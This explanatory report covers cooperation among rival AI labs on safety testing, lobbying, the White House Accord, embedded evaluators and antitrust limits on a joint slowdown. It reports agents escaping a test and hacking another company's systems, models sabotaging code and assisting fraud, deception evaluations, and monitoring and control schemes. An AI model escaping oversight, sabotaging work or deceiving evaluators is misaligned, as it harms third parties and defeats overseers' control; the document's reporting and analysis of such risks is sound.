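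The timing also made it easier for OpenAI to accept criticism. It had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so it could say in its report that the new model had reduced several of the weaknesses Anthropic found. Bad results for its older models were also much less damaging than bad results for the one it was trying to sell would have been.

Both sets of results have serious limits. OpenAI developed almost all of its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, which could have biased the scores. Most of its tests also used a text format that OpenAI doesn't recommend, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Some tests required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API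 doesn't let outsiders do. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out another model, o3-pro, because its testing tools didn't work well with the API that model required. All the scenarios were artificial, so the percentages don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

A rival's tests are most valuable when they find flaws that a lab's own tests miss. Suppose, hypothetically, that one lab's tests would find 60% of a model's serious flaws and a rival's would find 50%. If the tests miss flaws independently, 20% of the flaws (0.4 × 0.5) would escape both, so together the labs would find 80%. If the rival's tests find only flaws that the first lab's tests would also find, the total stays at 60%.

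The 2025 exercise seems to have fallen somewhere in between. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, which suggests considerable overlap. But Anthropic also tested for behaviors OpenAI had not focused on, such as whether a model would report its user's crimes to the authorities. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought shared standards and tools would make the next round easier.

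### The dispute over Claude

At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry.

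The companies still published their joint results a few weeks later, and researchers on both sides wanted to continue. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped the tests would become a "regular practice", and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said competition shouldn't prevent collaboration on safety.

Anthropic was willing to let OpenAI look for flaws in Claude, but not to let it use Claude to build a better product. The same access can serve both purposes, though. Someone who sends a model thousands of difficult questions may be testing its safety or collecting answers to train a competing model, and the model's owner can't always tell which.

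Since then Anthropic has continued to test other companies' models by itself. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists only one evaluation that it ran jointly with a rival. In October 2025 Anthropic published a study that used more than 300,000 queries to test how its own models and those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI handled conflicts between values. In July 2026 it described models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

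Anthropic has also given away its testing tools. Petri, which it released in October 2025, uses AI agents to put another model in situations and observe how it behaves. A later version added 70 scenarios. Bloom, released in December 2025, automatically writes tests for a behaviour the user chooses. A rival can download these tools and run them on an unreleased model without telling Anthropic anything, so it gets some of the benefit of a cross-evaluation without trusting anyone. But the rival also decides whether to share the results.

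### The second round that nearly happened

In 2026 the two companies discussed doing it again, this time under a legally binding contract, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, gives the proposed terms. Each company would have API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would test them for flaws and possible dangers. Each also guaranteed not to keep the other's data.

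In September, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the negotiations had reached the contracts stage and then failed. Ehsan saw the collapse as evidence of a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That conclusion is too strong for one failed deal, since the same companies had completed a voluntary exercise the year before.

However, the companies were discussing no deeper access than they had given in 2025, even though AI had become much more capable over the past year. Tests of released models can find only dangers that customers already face. A lab most needs a second opinion before release, when it can still hold a model back. Under this agreement, OpenAI's testers would have learned nothing about Mythos until Anthropic started selling it.

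The 2025 dispute is probably part of the reason for the guarantee about data. A company that tests another's model receives many of its answers, which could be useful for training. The other company may learn which dangers the tester is most worried about from its questions, and perhaps what its unreleased models can do. A contract can forbid a company to keep this material, but the other company would largely have to trust it to comply.

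The Information suggested that OpenAI might return to the idea as it responded to fears about its technology. By then, OpenAI wanted to be seen cooperating. In mid-September it said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### Separate discoveries, one announcement

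The labs have found it easier to warn the public together. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks carried out with AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories called for "collective action" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure.

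In a more striking case, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement on their own websites, each putting its own name first in the title. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to those standards and brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

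They had reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government's help with timing mattered because the previous few days had been confusing. On the Monday, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on some of the new standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency, backed by eight technology companies, called for faster upgrades, while officials separately said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the weekend's coordinated statements as an attempt to avoid a repeat of this.

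The two companies withheld nearly everything a competitor or an attacker would want. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries, and they restricted access to the findings. Nothing in the statement suggests that either showed the other how it had found the weaknesses, or even that they had found the same ones. They may have shared more in private, but the public record shows only that each reported to the government and that they then agreed on what to say publicly.

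That is more a joint announcement than joint research, but it is still useful cooperation. If one lab had announced its discovery alone, the public might have taken it for marketing, and the other lab would have been tempted to respond with a bigger claim. Two independent discoveries also make it more likely that someone else will soon find such weaknesses, so neither lab could have protected the public for long by staying silent. The companies made a similar point when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

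### Hostility or secrecy?

Rival labs freely share lists of problems, general arguments, testing tools, results on released models and warnings about outsiders who threaten them all. They withhold unreleased models, training methods and the details of dangerous discoveries. Personal hostility and commercial secrecy could both explain this withholding, but they would produce different patterns of sharing.

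Hostility does not seem to be the main obstacle to joint safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have a longer and more bitter history than most in the industry, carried out what OpenAI called the first major exercise of its kind, before any labs on better terms had done so. The two companies kept cooperating after their feud became public in February 2026. They were negotiating a second round of tests that year and issued a joint statement at the end of it. OpenAI's researchers had also worked with DeepMind on the 2017 paper while OpenAI's leaders were afraid of DeepMind.

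Secrecy is a better explanation, because it accounts for why both rounds of testing covered only models that customers could already use, and why the cryptography statement left out the methods. It also explains how the labs treat people they have no quarrel with. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. The evaluators were not competitors, but competitors could read whatever they published. Fear of embarrassment may also have played a part, since a company can hide an unflattering result by calling it a trade secret.

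Some of the withholding has nothing to do with competition. The labs would have had to keep their cryptographic methods from the public even if they had trusted each other, because criminals could have used them. Keeping a dangerous method from another lab that had found something similar could also be a reasonable precaution. The risk of criminal use by the public doesn't explain it, but each extra person who knows such a method makes a leak more likely.

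Distrust still matters, because how much a lab needs to hide depends on what it thinks a rival will do with the information. If Anthropic had been confident that OpenAI would use its access to Claude only for safety tests, it would have had less need for a clause about keeping data. A lab can distrust a rival's conduct in this way without personal dislike. Hostility among executives may make the distrust worse by encouraging each side to suspect the other's motives. It could also have contributed to the failure of the second round, which came in the year the feud was most public. But one failed negotiation is not enough to separate the effect of hostility from that of ordinary caution about contracts or worries about antitrust law.

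The researchers seem to be less of an obstacle. Zaremba and Carlini both wanted more joint testing, even though their companies were competing for the same customers and had just had a dispute over access to Claude. But researchers can no longer decide on joint tests by themselves, as they more or less could in 2016. A joint test in 2026 needed lawyers from both companies and an agreement that bound both companies.

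OpenAI has been more open with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that doesn't sell a rival model, than with Anthropic. In November 2026 it agreed to let Transluce staff work on its premises for six weeks and examine its internal tests for deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI had given Anthropic access only to models that any customer could use.

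## Have the labs worked together on safety law?

Rival labs have signed joint safety promises three times, in 2023, 2024 and 2026, each time at a government's invitation. None carried a penalty for breaking it. When legislators proposed rules with penalties, the labs usually lobbied separately and often on opposite sides. By 2026 OpenAI's president and Anthropic were also giving money to opposing political groups.

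### What they signed in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing their models before release, sharing information about risks with governments and one another, and protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, made similar promises that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that they would face no punishment for failing to follow through.

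Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero may only mean that a company did not disclose its security measures, which can be sensible, but a rival reading the same documents could not have told whether the company was protecting its weights.

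The companies made more specific promises in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, which some failed to do. They also agreed to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a unilateral pause is also in tension with the Seoul pledge. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and that it has not crossed one without adequate safeguards.

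### Three state bills

California's Senate Bill 1047, debated in 2024, went much further than either set of promises. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. It argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and asked them to drop a planned new agency and the power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Google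 and Meta objected to the bill, and Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Anthropic backed the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against it.

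OpenAI's main letter on the subject, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), doesn't mention the bill by name. In it, Lehane asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and was working with the federal agency that tests AI models, so under this proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

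Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, made some reasonable arguments. Federal agencies can run tests that need secret information, and states can't. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) also warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. But it may be much easier for a lab to leave a voluntary agreement with a federal agency than to avoid a state law.

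In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after changes that brought it closer to California's law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists the RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic supported and helped pass. But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had complained in June 2025 that the version then before the governor was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI welcomed the law when Hochul signed it.

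| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favoured it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Lobbied against it; asked for a stronger version in 2026 | Supported it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Welcomed it once the governor signed | Criticised an early version; later said it had supported the law |

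Arguments about compliance continued after the law passed. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

### OpenAI changes its mind

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI law it had lobbied against. It was the first major lab to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for this kind of behaviour during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity.

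By then OpenAI had tightened its controls, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The change to the law would have forced competitors to pay for similar precautions. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, as warning that the expense could become a "moat" around established firms. The revenue threshold would protect the smallest companies unless California lowered it, so the burden would fall mainly on OpenAI's larger rivals. Kimura also thought the precautions might be necessary. OpenAI had an obvious reason to take the danger more seriously, since its agents had just broken into someone else's systems.

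In Massachusetts, however, the two companies endorsed different versions of an AI safety bill, though both could truthfully tell the public that they supported one. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and it let the attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI's version had none of these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

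OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed over what a federal law should do to state laws. OpenAI had long argued for national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws, and on 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. Anthropic wanted a federal law too, but it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. It had also fought a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The disagreement became more important as each side began to fund election campaigns.

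### Opposing political money

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new $100 million network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support politicians friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year, according to NOTUS. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, attributes $50 million to Andreessen Horowitz's two founders and $25 million to Brockman himself, not OpenAI.

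Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs that support candidates who favour AI safety rules. In announcing the first donation, Anthropic (2026) complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed efforts to regulate AI.

It is unclear whether Anthropic was paying for election campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the first gift as a contribution to the congressional elections. When it announced the second, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Both descriptions could be fair, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for education can spend more of its other donors'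 money on elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. By mid-February, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million attacking him and Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Together the networks eventually spent $21.3 million on the race, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries, according to the Intercept's count as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

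Some OpenAI employees gave money to Public First's super PAC, which opposed a network that OpenAI's president had helped to fund. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the super PAC more than $2 million, and Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

In November, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). These figures combine the two industries, so they don't show how AI money did on its own. Leading the Future had also been cautious, spending only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October. Even a losing campaign could influence the law if legislators learned from it that writing an AI bill might bring millions of dollars of attack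 advertisements.

### Open models and Anthropic's isolation

The two companies were closer on open-weight models, and both warned policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful ones. Anthropic stressed that a developer can't repair such a model's safeguards after release, while OpenAI focused on distillation. Both sell access to closed models, so they would gain if the government restricted free alternatives. Critics such as David Sacks called their warnings regulatory capture.

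But the alliance was limited. OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that defended open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. OpenAI, which has its own open model, said it wanted a national framework for such models but did not explain how it would work.

Anthropic was alone in other disputes too. The Pentagon had excluded it in February. That summer the White House pointed out a security weakness, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. On Friday 24 July Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". Four days later Anthropic joined staff from its main rivals in publishing *Pacing the Frontier*, which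 showed that it was not alone in its general worry about the speed of AI development.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration had been arranging its own voluntary system. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to develop a framework for giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The leading labs discussed the rules at the White House in August. Smaller labs were unhappy that the government kept the rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

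On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
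- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They must have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Michael, who had called Anthropic hostile in July, attended as one of the task force's vice-chairs.

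The accord is more concrete than the promises of 2023, but it leaves a lot to the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies choose their auditors and write their own minimum standards, and that the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves.

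There was also disagreement behind the signatures about what should come next. The accord acknowledges that laws may eventually follow. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei already wanted compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

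### When do rivals agree?

Labs may agree to a rule when it binds all of them because none then falls behind by being careful, but this explanation works better after a law has passed than before. OpenAI resisted both SB 1047 and SB 53, although each would have applied to every large developer doing business in California. A common rule still costs money and exposes a company to lawsuits. OpenAI may also have doubted that state rules would bind everyone who mattered, since Lehane warned in his letter that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey them. Once SB 53 had passed, OpenAI could no longer avoid it, so it had more reason to care whether its competitors faced the same costs.

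Perhaps labs agree when the burden falls on someone else. This would fit their shared warnings about open models and Chinese distillation, and it may partly explain OpenAI's request to California. It doesn't explain why OpenAI signed Huang's letter, unless OpenAI cared more about its own open model and its relations with Nvidia. It also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's support for tests that its own models would have to pass every six months. Those tests might add less work for Anthropic than for its rivals, since it already does similar work, but a government with the power to block releases could also use it against Claude.

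Government invitations have the best record, since they produced all three sets of common promises. However, those promises required little of the labs, and labs sign undemanding statements without a government's help, as they did with *Pacing the Frontier* and the August letter about cyberattacks. Government involvement also doesn't always unite the labs, which backed competing bills in the Massachusetts legislature. A president who wants every company to take part probably has to offer terms that the most reluctant one will accept.

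A government seems able to bring in companies that their rivals can't. SpaceXAI was missing from *Pacing the Frontier*, but Musk signed the White House Accord. So did Brockman, whom Musk had tried in court that spring to remove from OpenAI.

Distrust explains less of the lobbying than the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic might suggest. Google and Meta had no comparable quarrel with Anthropic, but they also objected to SB 1047. The companies had different views about regulation and different commercial interests, which would have divided them even if their leaders had been friends. Distrust probably did more damage in the elections. If a rival's president is helping to pay for attacks on politicians a lab supports, the lab has good reason to doubt the rival's next proposal for a shared law.

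## Could rivals keep an agreement to slow down?

Rival labs have signed safety promises, tested each other's models and issued joint warnings without having to fall behind. But if a lab kept an agreement to slow down while a competitor secretly broke it, the lab could fall behind and lose customers and influence over how the technology develops. *Pacing the Frontier*, which lab staff signed in July 2026, said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September the heads of four leading American labs said they wanted to slow down anyway.

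### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time on 12 September. An hour later Musk, who had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". Altman posted his agreement at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, although "the details need working through", according to Berkowitz's timeline of the day.

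Amodei wanted to give companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm that it was safe, without halting training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July and attacked other companies' systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

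When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This reasonably explains why he changed his mind, and it also implies that Anthropic was right to keep going in 2023.

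The four men endorsed much more than they promised to do. The table includes Altman's description of embedded evaluators as a "great idea", reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

| Lab head | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | His own three-step plan | To admit embedded evaluators |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing the frontier | To admit embedded evaluators too |
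| Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's essay in general | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay | Nothing specific |

None of these statements specified a rate of progress, a date, or a training run that a lab would postpone. Berkowitz wrote the next morning that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. He also suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms someone else set.

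Even an endorsement that is easy to make can be useful in an assurance game, because each lab learns that the others may be willing to hold back. But a lab that meant to carry on at full speed would have had the same political reasons to endorse the essay, so its rivals couldn't learn much from the endorsement.

### The three steps and the Chinese labs

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, which a lab can let in without anyone else's agreement. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China's. He wrote that the steps did not have to follow that order strictly and that some might be much harder than others.

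He thought the easiest global agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Getting rival governments to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. But an inspector can count missiles much more easily than improvements to an algorithm. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much less ambitious than a speed limit.

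Amodei accepts that, until China agrees to something more, American labs can go slowly only for as long as their lead lasts. He would like to gain an extra year or two. Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months. If he was right and Chinese labs carried on as before, American labs would use up their lead before gaining even one year.

The limit is looser if Chinese labs slow down when American ones do. The AI Futures Project argues that they would, because they copy American work. Suppose, as an invented example, that Chinese labs lose one month for every two that American labs lose. American labs could then delay for 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei wants, but this would use up their entire lead of six to nine months.

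A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, which is one reason Amodei also wants to keep American controls on exports to China. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The slowdown and the export controls are consistent from Anthropic's point of view, but a Chinese official might reasonably see them as a request to slow down from people who are also trying to leave China further behind. Inspection would not remove that suspicion, because the suspicion is about what the Americans intend to do with their lead.

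### What an embedded evaluator can see

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and could examine both a lab's finished models and how it trains them. They would check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. This is much deeper access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025, when they tested only models that customers could already use.

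Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun admitting such evaluators. The most detailed public example of their access comes from METR, whose evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting a month before Amodei made his promise. Together they worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. This partly answers Karpf's concern about evaluators' independence, but Anthropic still decided whom to let in.

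METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving at tasks with a clear goal about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. One index of test scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

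The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the real figure was above two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

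The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but the factor of two mattered because Anthropic had chosen to report against it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A competitor that read only the public report would have been more reassured than METR was.

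But competitors still can't see most of what METR saw. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended heavily on that material.

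Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sincere. A detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help OpenAI or Google do the same, and everyone would then go faster. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. But a competitor would need much of the same evidence to judge whether Anthropic was slowing down. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to read it. OpenAI would therefore have to accept METR's reading of ambiguous evidence that OpenAI itself was not allowed to see.

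That is still better than accepting Anthropic's word, but it helps only if OpenAI trusts METR. Sacks, for one, considers METR too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. The labs might do better with a single evaluator that they all trusted and that worked inside each lab. It could compare their progress without revealing any lab's secrets to the others, although its staff would then know the whole industry's secrets.

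Labs could also disagree about whether one of them had broken a limit, because progress is hard to measure. Suppose they agreed that no lab's models should improve at more than 1.5 times the old rate. METR's main estimate from test scores is 1.9, which would suggest that Anthropic had broken the agreement. But 1.5 is at the bottom of the confidence interval, and Anthropic could point to another analysis that gave 1.1. A lab that already distrusted Anthropic would believe the estimate of 1.9.

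An evaluator could more easily check some other limits, such as when a large training run begins or how much computing power it uses. But a lab could obey those limits and still make fast progress through better algorithms. Evaluators would also have to work faster. METR's assessment took over eleven weeks, which is long enough for a lab to break a short agreement and finish the prohibited work before anyone reported it.

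### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Even if labs could check on one another, American competition law might stop them from agreeing to slow down. The first section of the Sherman Act, the main such law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". That could cover a promise between competing labs to slow down, though not a lab's decision to slow down by itself.

Courts judge most agreements of this sort by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Price-fixing is one, and agreeing to limit output is another, because companies that jointly supply less can usually charge more. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause looks very much like a limit on output, because the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

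A court might apply the rule of reason instead, but the labs could still lose. An American engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not decide otherwise for their own trade.

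Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. A lab could only find out by risking years of litigation and damages of three times the loss it had caused. Even if the federal government promised not to prosecute, state attorneys general could still sue.

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The paper describes four versions of this scheme. The table sets out Felstead's view of the legal risk, including what would happen if Congress required developers to stop.

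| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective | The developers, who agree the conditions in advance | High, because a court may see a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | One auditor, who tests several developers' models | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
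| Legal | The government, by law | Largely gone, because the developers are obeying the law |

Labs that distrust one another would want firm commitments, notice of each other's failures, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Labs that trusted each other could more easily manage with informal, parallel restraint, which is weaker but carries much less legal risk.

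In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees an antitrust problem in OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to agree to accept the help, and the two companies might then have an anticompetitive agreement to limit output. Felstead also suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 cross-evaluation covered only public models, though commercial secrecy would explain that just as well.

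Other lawyers are less worried. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also thought existing law was adequate, and many wanted official guidance. Several mentioned the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would treat a proposed action.

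One of those experts raised a deeper objection, citing the engineers' case. The expert argued that agencies are not qualified to decide that safety outweighs harm to competition, and that if they did, people with other political aims would soon ask for the same treatment. The expert still wanted guidance, because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Hanley and Rao, who call the request for an exemption a ruse, would presumably add that the companies have not earned one.

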